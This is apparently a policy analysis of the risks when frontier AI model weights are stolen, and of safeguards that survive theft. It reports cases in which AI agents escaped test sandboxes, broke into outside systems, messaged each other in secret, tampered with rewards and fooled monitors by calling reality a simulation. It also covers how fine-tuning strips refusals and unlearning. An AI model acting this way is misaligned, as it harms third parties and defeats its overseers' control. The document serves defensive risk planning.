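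Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306, and four other models scored around 0.2. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, were the least affected, which is mildly reassuring about the models a thief would want. However, Gemma's low average of 0.079 includes a score of 0.425 for deception. Qwen's score may be near zero because the researchers' lightweight training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. A thief with the full weights could retrain all of it. Ministral's score may partly reflect a general loss of ability, and each model had only one training run per dataset.

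What the thief trains on matters a lot. When Domingues and colleagues used the same prompts with good answers, the scores stayed near zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a similar check by Betley's team, in which most of the broad misbehavior disappeared when the team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. A thief who trains a model for criminal hacking is less likely to use such innocent framing, and may not know that it matters.

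Training on harmless data can also make a model more willing to go along with harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes training two small, older models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on maths problems, sentiment classification and code. Harmful requests succeeded more often afterwards, and more often still when the data included harmful examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews one proposed explanation, that refusal training mainly affects the first words of an answer and a small part of the weights. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the effect also depends on which harmless examples are used. A thief might welcome a more compliant model, but these results don't address whether it would tend to cause harm unprompted.

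A thief who noticed the damage might be able to prevent it. *Persona Subspace* traced broad misbehavior to a pattern of internal activity, a kind of harmful character, that was present before the narrow training. Blocking the pattern throughout training cut the rate of broad misbehavior from 27.7 per cent to zero, but editing the weights afterwards didn't remove the tendency. Adjusting the pace of training may not help much either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested several schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempted repairs hid the problem, so that a model passed standard tests but misbehaved when particular cues appeared.

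Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports the experiment closest to how a serious thief would improve a leading model. The experiment used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. If a task has a flaw that lets the model cheat, training rewards the cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real tasks with such flaws. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

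The trained model became dangerous without anyone asking it to, and a thief could accidentally cause the same result by training on flawed tasks. The flaws are easy to miss. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems, including opportunities to cheat. A thief with fewer experienced staff would probably miss more. But Anthropic chose the 80 tasks for their flaws, and 80 flawed tasks scattered among thousands of sound ones might do less damage.

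Removing refusals carefully seems to be much less harmful. For the February report, Anthropic assessed a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it had trained to refuse less. Measures of deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage rose modestly but stayed within the very low range of recent models. However, the retrained model became significantly more cooperative when its instructions described it as having already copied its weights out. Anthropic saw little sign of severe or hidden problems, though the assessment was light and Anthropic had done the training itself. Planners can therefore treat serious accidental damage as a real possibility after heavy retraining, but not as the normal result of removing refusals.

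### Harmful goals given on purpose

A thief might deliberately make a model dangerous by having it pursue a political cause, obey one official above all others or keep attacking an enemy without further orders. The thief loses control if the model carries that goal further than the thief meant, or keeps acting on it after the thief tries to stop it.

Giving a model bad tendencies is evidently possible. In the *Persona Subspace* experiments, researchers added the harmful pattern to a model that had received no narrow training, and the more of it they added, the more often the model misbehaved, up to a rate of 45.4 per cent. But that result concerns harmful answers and doesn't show that a thief could install a lasting goal that a model would pursue competently for months.

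Some of Anthropic's reassurances about planted goals don't apply when a thief runs the model. In February, Anthropic doubted that a model could corrupt its successors with subtly poisoned training data, partly because the poisoned data would have to compete with a large amount of ordinary data. Anthropic also filters and spot-checks its training data. A thief who wants to change a stolen model chooses all the new data, and nobody else checks it.

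Attackers' motives limit this route more than their skills do. A crime syndicate wants money, and an AI that pursued its own aims would serve that goal poorly. A few states or extremist groups might accept the danger, or not believe in it. There seems to be no public evidence on how many would, so a planner should record this route as possible for those attackers without relying heavily on any percentage estimate.

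### Wide autonomy without monitoring

A stolen model may also do harm even if the thief doesn't change its alignment, because the thief gives it a long task, broad access and no supervision. Until 2026, most of the evidence of such behavior came from simulations. In recent simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. In the summer of 2026, tests at OpenAI and Anthropic produced real cases.

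OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways out of the test environment, left one another messages in a shared system and pooled their work. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently in search of ways to pass the test. Later they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model did most of the damage. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes the case as a sign that models can carry out complex attacks, particularly without their usual safeguards.

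Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents tried increasingly risky methods rather than give up. Some refused to take part, while others had doubts but went ahead after another agent told them to.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents on 30 July, and a later search found a fourth. The four incidents involved seven test runs and four Claude models. Each model was told to attack a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. All four models gained unauthorized access to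 real systems. In August, the UK's AISI reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately included internet access.

Mythos 5's behavior in the first set worried Anthropic most. The model published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a credential it obtained that way to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that they were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when researchers added signs that nobody had authorized an attack.

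These incidents resemble a thief's use of a stolen hacking model in some important ways. The models had hacking tasks, plenty of time and none of the cyber safeguards on the public versions. A thief would create the same conditions on purpose. The thief could also claim to have authorized the attack, which would weaken the restraint that Opus 4.7 showed.

Filters on the publicly available Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which wasn't running during these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But one type of Anthropic monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A monitor that a thief bought or built could fail in the same way.

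But no one had stolen or retrained any of these models, and the tests were unusually likely to encourage persistence and rule-breaking. Anthropic found no coordination among its agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's agents did sometimes drop their own tasks to help the group, but the company could still shut the runs down. The incidents are therefore good evidence that an unmonitored model can do unauthorized damage while pursuing a human's task, but much weaker evidence that a stolen copy would resist its thief or cause a catastrophe.

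### A narrower lead and less safety work

A theft could also increase the danger from models that nobody stole. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend two months fixing a safety problem. It would still be four months ahead afterward. But if the rival steals the latest model and catches up, those two months would put the developer behind. Its managers might skip the work, and the rival might skip its own safety work to keep up.

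Wasil and colleagues describe how such pressure could lead to loss of control, though in their fictional scenario it comes from ordinary competition, not theft. A company's tests show that a new model has dangerous abilities, and staff aren't sure its safeguards are good enough. They let it automate AI research anyway because they fear that a careless competitor will build something similar and overtake them. Progress accelerates until nobody can control it. The scenario is meant to help governments prepare and isn't evidence of how likely this outcome is.

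Safety work takes time that a developer under pressure might not spend. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year. In February it had also discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after finding signs of cheating. Both companies did this while competing closely, so a small lead doesn't always prevent caution. A public accident may also push companies to be more cautious.

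The size of the effect depends on what the thief can do next. If a rival catches up through the theft but then improves its models half as fast as the developer, the developer regains a two-month lead after four months. A rival with plenty of chips and researchers might stay level. The theft could even reduce pressure on a rival that had been cutting corners to catch up.

Managers who plan as if a rival has their model could use that assumption as a reason to go faster, even if no theft has occurred. An actual theft wouldn't have this effect if the developer didn't know about it. Planners should therefore state that presumed theft isn't evidence that the developer has lost its lead, and should ask for separate evidence about how fast rivals are progressing.

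### How much control a thief would keep

Thieves have good reasons to want a model they can control. An intelligence service doesn't want an agent that attacks the wrong target, reveals an operation or breaks into the service's own network, as OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's. A state could monitor the model and restrict its permissions itself, and it might do this better than a hurried company, at least for secret work.

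A thief who wants to control a stolen model may still fail to. OpenAI also wanted control of its models. One of its teams noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand how serious that activity was. A thief would face similar problems while knowing less about the model and having nobody at the developer to ask.

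The model's trained-in values may help, since copying the weights doesn't change them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, tells it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. An unmodified copy that had learned this well should refuse a thief too. The constitution's absolute rules restrict Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop other people, so the copy should decline the work without fighting the thief. But refusals give the thief a reason to retrain the model, which could remove the values behind them. Those values would probably last longest in a copy used for ordinary work, such as translation or routine programming.

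A thief's computing power also limits how many serious unwanted actions a stolen model takes. Under the invented figures in the table, a copy with none of the developer's protections would take 400 such actions a year if it did as much work as the developer's copies. A gang that could run only a thousandth as much would see 0.4 a year, fewer than the developer's 2. A state that could run a tenth as much would see 40. If that state monitored the model and restricted its permissions as well as the developer does, the number would fall to 1.6.

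OpenAI's incident partly supports this argument, because the agents mainly responsible used extremely large amounts of compute and pooled work from many runs. A thief with a few dozen chips would struggle to repeat that. But each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of Claude working for about 10 to 34 hours, which such a thief could manage. A shortage of chips therefore makes accidents rarer but doesn't rule them out.

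The estimate has a different form from the one for misuse. There, an attacker used either the stolen copy or the guarded service. Here, the developer's copies keep running after the theft, so the stolen copy's risk comes on top of theirs. If *D* is the expected number of serious unwanted actions at the developer, *T* the number at the thief and *e* the chance of theft, the total is:

*D* + *e* × *T*

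If the careless state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model, the total is 2 + 0.5 × 40, or 22. For the careful state, it is 2.8. If the planner presumes the theft instead, the totals rise to 42 and 3.6. In this example, how the thief runs the model matters far more than whether the planner uses a probability or a presumption, so reviewers should ask what a developer has assumed about the thief's competence. The totals count incidents without weighing their severity. They also leave out retraining damage, which could raise *T* considerably, and the effects of a narrower lead, which could raise *D*.

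### Models that copy themselves out

Everything so far assumes that people stole the weights. A model might also copy its own weights to an outside computer and run there without permission. Anthropic calls this self-exfiltration and treats it as a separate danger. Both leave a copy outside the developer's control, but evidence that one is unlikely may be irrelevant to the other.

Anthropic's February argument about self-exfiltration depends partly on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no sign of hidden goals that would lead it to escape, and an attempt would probably have been clumsy enough for monitors to notice. Even after escaping, the model would have had to pay for or steal computing power, and might have shut down because of a lack of money or a technical fault. Anthropic concluded that the potential for catastrophic harm was low compared with most of the other dangers it considered.

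A human thief removes most of these obstacles. The model needn't try to escape, because the thief copies it. The thief also supplies the computers, pays for the electricity and restarts the model when it fails. Evidence that a model is unlikely to escape on its own is therefore almost no evidence that people won't steal it. Defenses against foreign spies may also do little to stop a model that already works inside the company with broad permissions.

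Anthropic points out that an escaped model might end up on machines less secure than the company's own, where criminals or spies could steal it even if the escape itself did no harm. A confirmed escape should therefore prompt a review of every "not exposed" verdict for that model.

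## Choosing safeguards that still work after theft

Once a copy of the weights has left the developer's systems, whether a spy took it or the model copied itself out, the developer can do nothing more to it. Any protection has to be in place already, whether in the weights, in how the developer stores and runs them, or in the outside world where an attacker would use the model.

Different protections lower different parts of the misuse formula. Filters and account bans lower only the harm through the guarded service (*S*). A safeguard in the weights lowers the harm with a stolen copy (*H*) if it survives further training. Encryption and special hardware lower the chance that an attacker holds the weights (*e*), because a thief who can't run the file doesn't have a usable model. Repairs to the software that an attacker would target lower both *H* and *S*, since neither thieves nor customers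 can exploit a repaired flaw.

The estimated risk in the earlier example of the flaw-finding model was 33.7 units. The table shows the new total if a safeguard halves one or more of the inputs for every attacker.

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 33.7 |
| Half the harm through the service (*S*) | 30.3 |
| Half the chance of theft (*e*) | 21.3 |
| Half the harm with stolen weights (*H*) | 20.2 |
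| Half of both kinds of harm (*H* and *S*) | 16.8 |

Halving *H* is much harder than halving *S*, though, and several well-known methods don't come close.

### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training is a common safeguard in the weights, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make it harder to undo. Some of these methods simulate a thief's retraining during safety training and adjust the model until it keeps refusing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It tuned each attack to each model, as a patient thief would. It excluded any result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that always complies but has lost its abilities is little use to a criminal.

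The researchers graded answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific, convincing help with harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. One defence lowered the score under the strongest attack by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to about 0.18, even before any attack.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, and none withstood a full-strength attack. One did well against a weak attack in which only 2 per cent of the retraining data was harmful, cutting one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. That may interest a company that lets customers retrain its models under supervision, but a thief has no reason to use so little harmful data.

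Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples or more. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

Unlearning aims to erase the knowledge itself. One common approach scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects while keeping it steady on others. But the knowledge seems to remain, because retraining brings it back quickly, often within dozens of steps according to Casper and colleagues. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its newer method erased knowledge much better than rival methods in one test, but the method still became less effective when the researchers retrained the model on the erased material.

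A planner should therefore assume that refusals and unlearning offer almost no protection against a thief who can retrain a model. They may hinder an amateur who gets a leaked copy, but only until somebody shares a retrained copy. People have already retrained thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A thief can't recover knowledge that the model never learned, so developers can also filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that serves as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the main training text. A less strict version sent some of these documents to a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than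 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. On questions that didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their performance on unrelated subjects didn't measurably drop. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training.

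The 305 million tokens of retraining are still only about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion used in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. Four retraining runs took 17 hours on two chips, or 8.5 chip-hours each, which they round up to 10 and price at $5 per chip-hour.

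Finding the right text may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good material could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert effort. An amateur on RAND's scale (OC1) could afford the computing but not the data. A crime syndicate (OC3) could afford both, and a state weapons programme may already have the data. Filtering therefore protects mainly against small groups, who would probably get the model only after a more capable thief lost control of it. Filtering wouldn't protect against these groups either if the thief had already restored the missing knowledge.

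Later work gives mixed evidence on how durable filtering is. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents reduced the equivalent computing power only about thirtyfold. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging.

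Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to undo the word-level filter as to undo unlearning. For whole-document filtering, which is closer to the method in *Deep Ignorance*, the ratio was only 1.5. The studies differ in their subjects, models and unlearning methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. But Rathi and Radford looked for the retraining speed that undid each safeguard fastest, which may explain part of the gap. *DETER* (2026) cites other work in which stronger retraining substantially reduced the durability found in earlier tests.

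Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on specialised models that predict the properties of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much for viral proteins. Retraining on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

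The cost of undoing the filter rose three- to sixfold as the protein models grew from 650 million to 3 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but a rough calculation suggests that well-funded thieves could still afford it. Retraining a language model a hundred times the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance* on the same amount of text would cost about $5,000. If it needed ten times as much text, it would cost about $50,000, still a small part of a syndicate's million-dollar budget.

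Filtering also has a gap that retraining tests don't reveal. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions along with a summary of the relevant paper, the models answered well. A thief who can find the right papers could do the same, although such a person may not gain much from the model. Unlearning helped to close this gap, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised their scores on questions about real biology.

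Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science. Casper and colleagues report weaker results for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. A biology filter therefore does not protect against the alignment damage that a thief's retraining might cause. They also cite Wallace and colleagues' finding that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They leave open whether filtering would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

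### What filtering costs legitimate users

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including doctors and vaccine researchers. After Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the training data, their model became slightly worse at biology, though not at other sciences. It also answered ordinary health questions with nonsense, once describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Training the model to refuse such questions could help, and refusal training worked better after word-level filtering than on an unfiltered model.

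How much useful knowledge a filter removes depends on how broadly the developer applies it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak filter, which dropped only Wikipedia's biology articles, with a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The weak filter left some biology in articles on related subjects, while the strict one removed much harmless chemistry. The paper proposes steering biology into a small set of weights during training and then deleting those weights. In its tests, this removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge.

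A developer could also keep those weights as a separate part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with detachable modules for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Trusted users could have the relevant module, and everyone else would use the model without it. This would help against theft only if the developer stored the modules apart from the main model, on fewer and better guarded machines.

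O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way to serve trusted users. A developer could filter the model and then let approved researchers connect it to a database of sensitive papers. This would work because a filtered model can still use documents it is given, which is also why filtering is less effective after a theft. The database would need protection too, since a thief with both would have most of what the filter removed.

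### Copies that won't run

A developer that needs the dangerous knowledge in its model can still try to make a stolen copy useless. The simplest way is to encrypt the weights and keep the key elsewhere. But ordinary chips can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the developer must decrypt them to run the model. Encryption protects backups and files in transit much better than copies in use.

Confidential computing reduces that weakness. The processor sets aside a sealed area with encrypted memory and proves which program is running there before the developer hands over the key. In principle, not even the administrators of a rented data centre can read the weights. That would be particularly useful against cloud partners' staff, whom the exposure table lists as "uncertain".

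In their July 2026 agenda for the field, Gekker and colleagues describe several limits. Most current work covers running a finished model, but training also produces intermediate copies that are just as sensitive. Chips from different makers have no common way to prove that the sealed area is genuine. Even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The designers of these systems didn't build them to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states.

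For those attackers, the agenda proposes a secure weight module, a device that would hold the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system to break into and would accept only a narrow set of requests. Leading firms estimate that developing sufficient tamper resistance alone will take 18 months to four years, and the complete device is probably several years from production. Even a perfect module wouldn't prevent distillation, because it would have to send out answers.

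Other ideas are further from practical use. A developer could lock a model to particular certified chips, but Casper and colleagues expect the need for specialised hardware to limit this to niche uses. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

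All these measures affect whether an attacker can get usable weights, so they belong in the exposure verdict. A planner who marks a model "not exposed" because of encryption shouldn't also lower the estimate of harm for the same reason. If the thief also gets the key, the harm is as great as it would be without encryption.

### Repairing software before attackers have equal tools

If a thief gets a working copy of the flaw-finding model, the best remaining protection is to have fixed the flaws already. In April 2026 Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Project Glasswing. It held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, which a model without knowledge of attacks would have helped very little.

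Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real but rated only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical, so the model fairly often overstated how severe a flaw was.

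Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source software, who had fixed 75. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 1,596 flaws reported and 97 confirmed as fixed, or 6 per cent. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The counts probably understate how many flaws will eventually be fixed, because many maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public.

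Companies can fix flaws in their own code faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project.

Fixing only some of a system's flaws reduces the risk of a break-in by less than the share fixed, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank's software has 100 flaws, and each gives a thief an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking in. The thief's overall chance of getting in is over 99 per cent. Fixing 60 of the flaws lowers it only to 87 per cent, and fixing 90 lowers it to 40 per cent.

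Searching for flaws also creates secrets that need protection. In May, Anthropic had a list of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported, and someone who stole the list could use it without the model. Publishing a fix also carries a risk, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

Each installed repair would still work against a stolen copy of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's limits on who could use the model would not. The counts don't show how many attacks Glasswing prevented.

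### DNA orders, dangerous data and warnings

Nobody can patch the human body as quickly as a browser, so biological defences have to block other steps. Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and compare each order with a list of genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins. These checks work the same way whether the customer had help from a stolen model, a public one or a textbook. They fail if a supplier skips them or if a dangerous sequence doesn't resemble anything on the list, which may happen more often as AI gets better at designing new proteins. They also wouldn't stop a state that can make its own DNA.

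Governments and scientists could also restrict the data a thief would need to restore a model's missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. Their protein models needed data from a virus family to become good at predicting its proteins, and data from other families were a poor substitute. However, most of the relevant protein data are already public, so new restrictions would work best for data not yet published.

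A developer that has tested a model without safeguards also knows which attacks the model would make easier for a thief. It can warn governments before any theft, so they can strengthen the likely targets first. Gekker and colleagues report that existing channels weren't designed for competing developers to share information about AI incidents consistently. They propose a dedicated organisation like those in finance and energy, with legal protection for companies that report in good faith.

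They also want joint incident response plans that cover decisions such as when to cut off access or return to an earlier version of a model. Neither step would affect a stolen copy. A plan for theft needs to cover other decisions, such as which hospitals and banks to warn and which repairs to speed up. A warning helps only if the recipients have the staff and money to act on it.

### The safeguards compared

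| Safeguard | Attackers affected | Survives theft? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and account bans | Customers of the service | No | Strong; a thief can simply run the model without them |
| Refusal training, including tamper-resistant versions | People who can't retrain a model | Copied with the weights, but easily removed | Strong; Hossain and colleagues overcame it in all 21 models |
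| Unlearning | People who can't retrain a model | Copied with the weights, but easily reversed | Strong; several research teams have reversed it |
| Filtering biology from training data | Mainly OC1 and OC2 with a leaked copy | Partly, until someone restores the knowledge | Moderate; good experiments, but on small models and stand-in subjects |
| Filtering hacking from training data | Unclear | Unclear | Weak |
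| Detachable modules | Thieves who get only the main model | Yes, if the module stays safe | Weak; early experiments on small models |
| Encrypted files | Thieves without the key | Yes, while the key and the encryption hold | Strong for stored files; doesn't cover running copies |
| Confidential computing | Cloud staff and many outside attackers, but not OC5 | Yes, if the sealed area holds | Moderate; the hardware exists, but large-scale use is immature |
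| Secure weight modules | Up to OC5, if they work as intended | Yes, in principle | None yet; still a proposal |
| Repairing software | Anyone who uses the model for hacking | Yes | Strong that it finds flaws; weak on harm prevented |
| Screening DNA orders | Individuals and groups that have to buy DNA | Yes | Uncertain; depends on how many suppliers screen and how well |
| Warning governments | Any, if the recipients can act | Yes | Weak; mostly expert judgement |

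## Deciding whether to train, use internally or release

An attacker can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, which may be months before the developer releases the model. Anthropic (2026) accepts this in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals to governments, writing that a model that is safe to deploy "is not safe if it can be stolen". Considering a model's dangers only when deciding whether to release it is therefore too late.

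### Exposure begins before release

Withholding a model from release keeps customers from using it, but does not stop an attacker who can steal the weights and run the model without an account.

In the running example, the flaw-finding model's estimated risk was 33.7 units with the service open to customers. If the developer keeps the model inside the company, the harm through the service disappears but the harm from theft remains. That leaves 27 units, a reduction of only a fifth. A developer that ignored theft would have estimated the initial risk at 9 units and concluded that holding the model back removed all of it.

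Keeping a model internal may also make theft somewhat less likely, because a released model usually runs at more sites and its publicity may attract thieves. But a model that thousands of employees and AI agents use every day also runs on many machines, so the reduction could be small.

Postponing a release also gives a successful thief more time with the model before anyone else outside the company has it. Suppose usable weights exist for five months before release, three in late training and two in internal use. If a state service has a 50 per cent chance of stealing them in a year, it has a 25 per cent chance of having them by release day. Postponing the release by two months raises that to 33 per cent. The delay doesn't cause any thefts, since the weights would have been at least as exposed after a release.

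Capability thresholds therefore need to apply before release. If a developer tests a finished model, finds that it has crossed a threshold and only then starts to improve security, the weights have been exposed since training. The developer has to forecast a model's capabilities, test the model during training, and have the security ready before it reaches the threshold.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, partly reflected this. It set conditions under which the company could "deploy or store" a model, so even keeping the weights needed a justification. It also required testers to assume that theft was possible and to test versions without safety training. But a model could cross a capability threshold some time before anyone knew, because a full assessment could take about a month and was due only when a model was notably more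 capable than the last one assessed or after six months of improvements in technique.

The same policy offers a precedent for presumed exposure. Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it. OpenAI reasoned similarly about its Astra model in August 2026. Both companies were willing to presume a dangerous capability they couldn't rule out, and presumed exposure applies the same reasoning to theft.

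### Model 2 and the limits of keeping a model inside

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had a model, Model 2, that appeared stronger than its best released one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company had no plans to release it but used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described the improvement over its other models as noticeable on many internal tasks, but smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

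Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release. It didn't present this as a safety delay, but keeping the model internal had some of the effects of one. Outsiders couldn't jailbreak it, use it to plan an attack or distil its answers into a model of their own.

It had no such effect on a state service or a well-placed insider, the two kinds of attacker that Anthropic's report put outside the scope of its protections. A planner should mark Model 2 as exposed to state services and at least uncertain for insiders. Heavy internal use also gives a model more opportunities to take unauthorised actions. If later models are trained on some of the data it generates, its flaws could reach customers who never use it.

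It is hard to tell how much a thief would gain from Model 2. Its modest improvement over Mythos 5 suggests a modest gain. But Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in ability. An unreleased model also gets less scrutiny from customers and outside researchers, who often find problems that a developer's tests missed.

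The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, requires the company to publish a risk analysis of an internal model within 30 days of finding that it poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. That duty covers only risks from misalignment and automated research. A model that was unusually dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons wouldn't trigger the duty until Anthropic released it. A thief could misuse the model before then, so waiting for release makes sense only if the model can't be stolen.

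### Astra and a delay of four weeks

OpenAI slowed work on Astra because the model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule this out. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The evidence came from tests over the previous few days, so the weights already existed when OpenAI learned how dangerous they might be.

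OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access, and better protection and encryption of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

This came on top of a separate slowdown after the break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. It restarted its largest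 planned training run on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first announcement.

The delay improved safety most in the service and in the model's own behaviour. When testers tried to get round the safeguards against hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the weeks of delay and how much was already built into Astra.

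Some of the work also made theft harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation during internal development and encrypted checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Pausing workloads until they met the new standard probably helped too, because a workload that isn't running doesn't need a decrypted copy of the weights.

None of this would affect a copy stolen before August. There is also no public evidence that the new controls would stop a state service, since OpenAI named no class of attacker or security level. *Path to Astra* lists two routes to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model acting without authorisation. A thief could count as a malicious user, but for that route OpenAI describes refusals, filters and extra caution with risky accounts, which do little once someone has stolen the weights.

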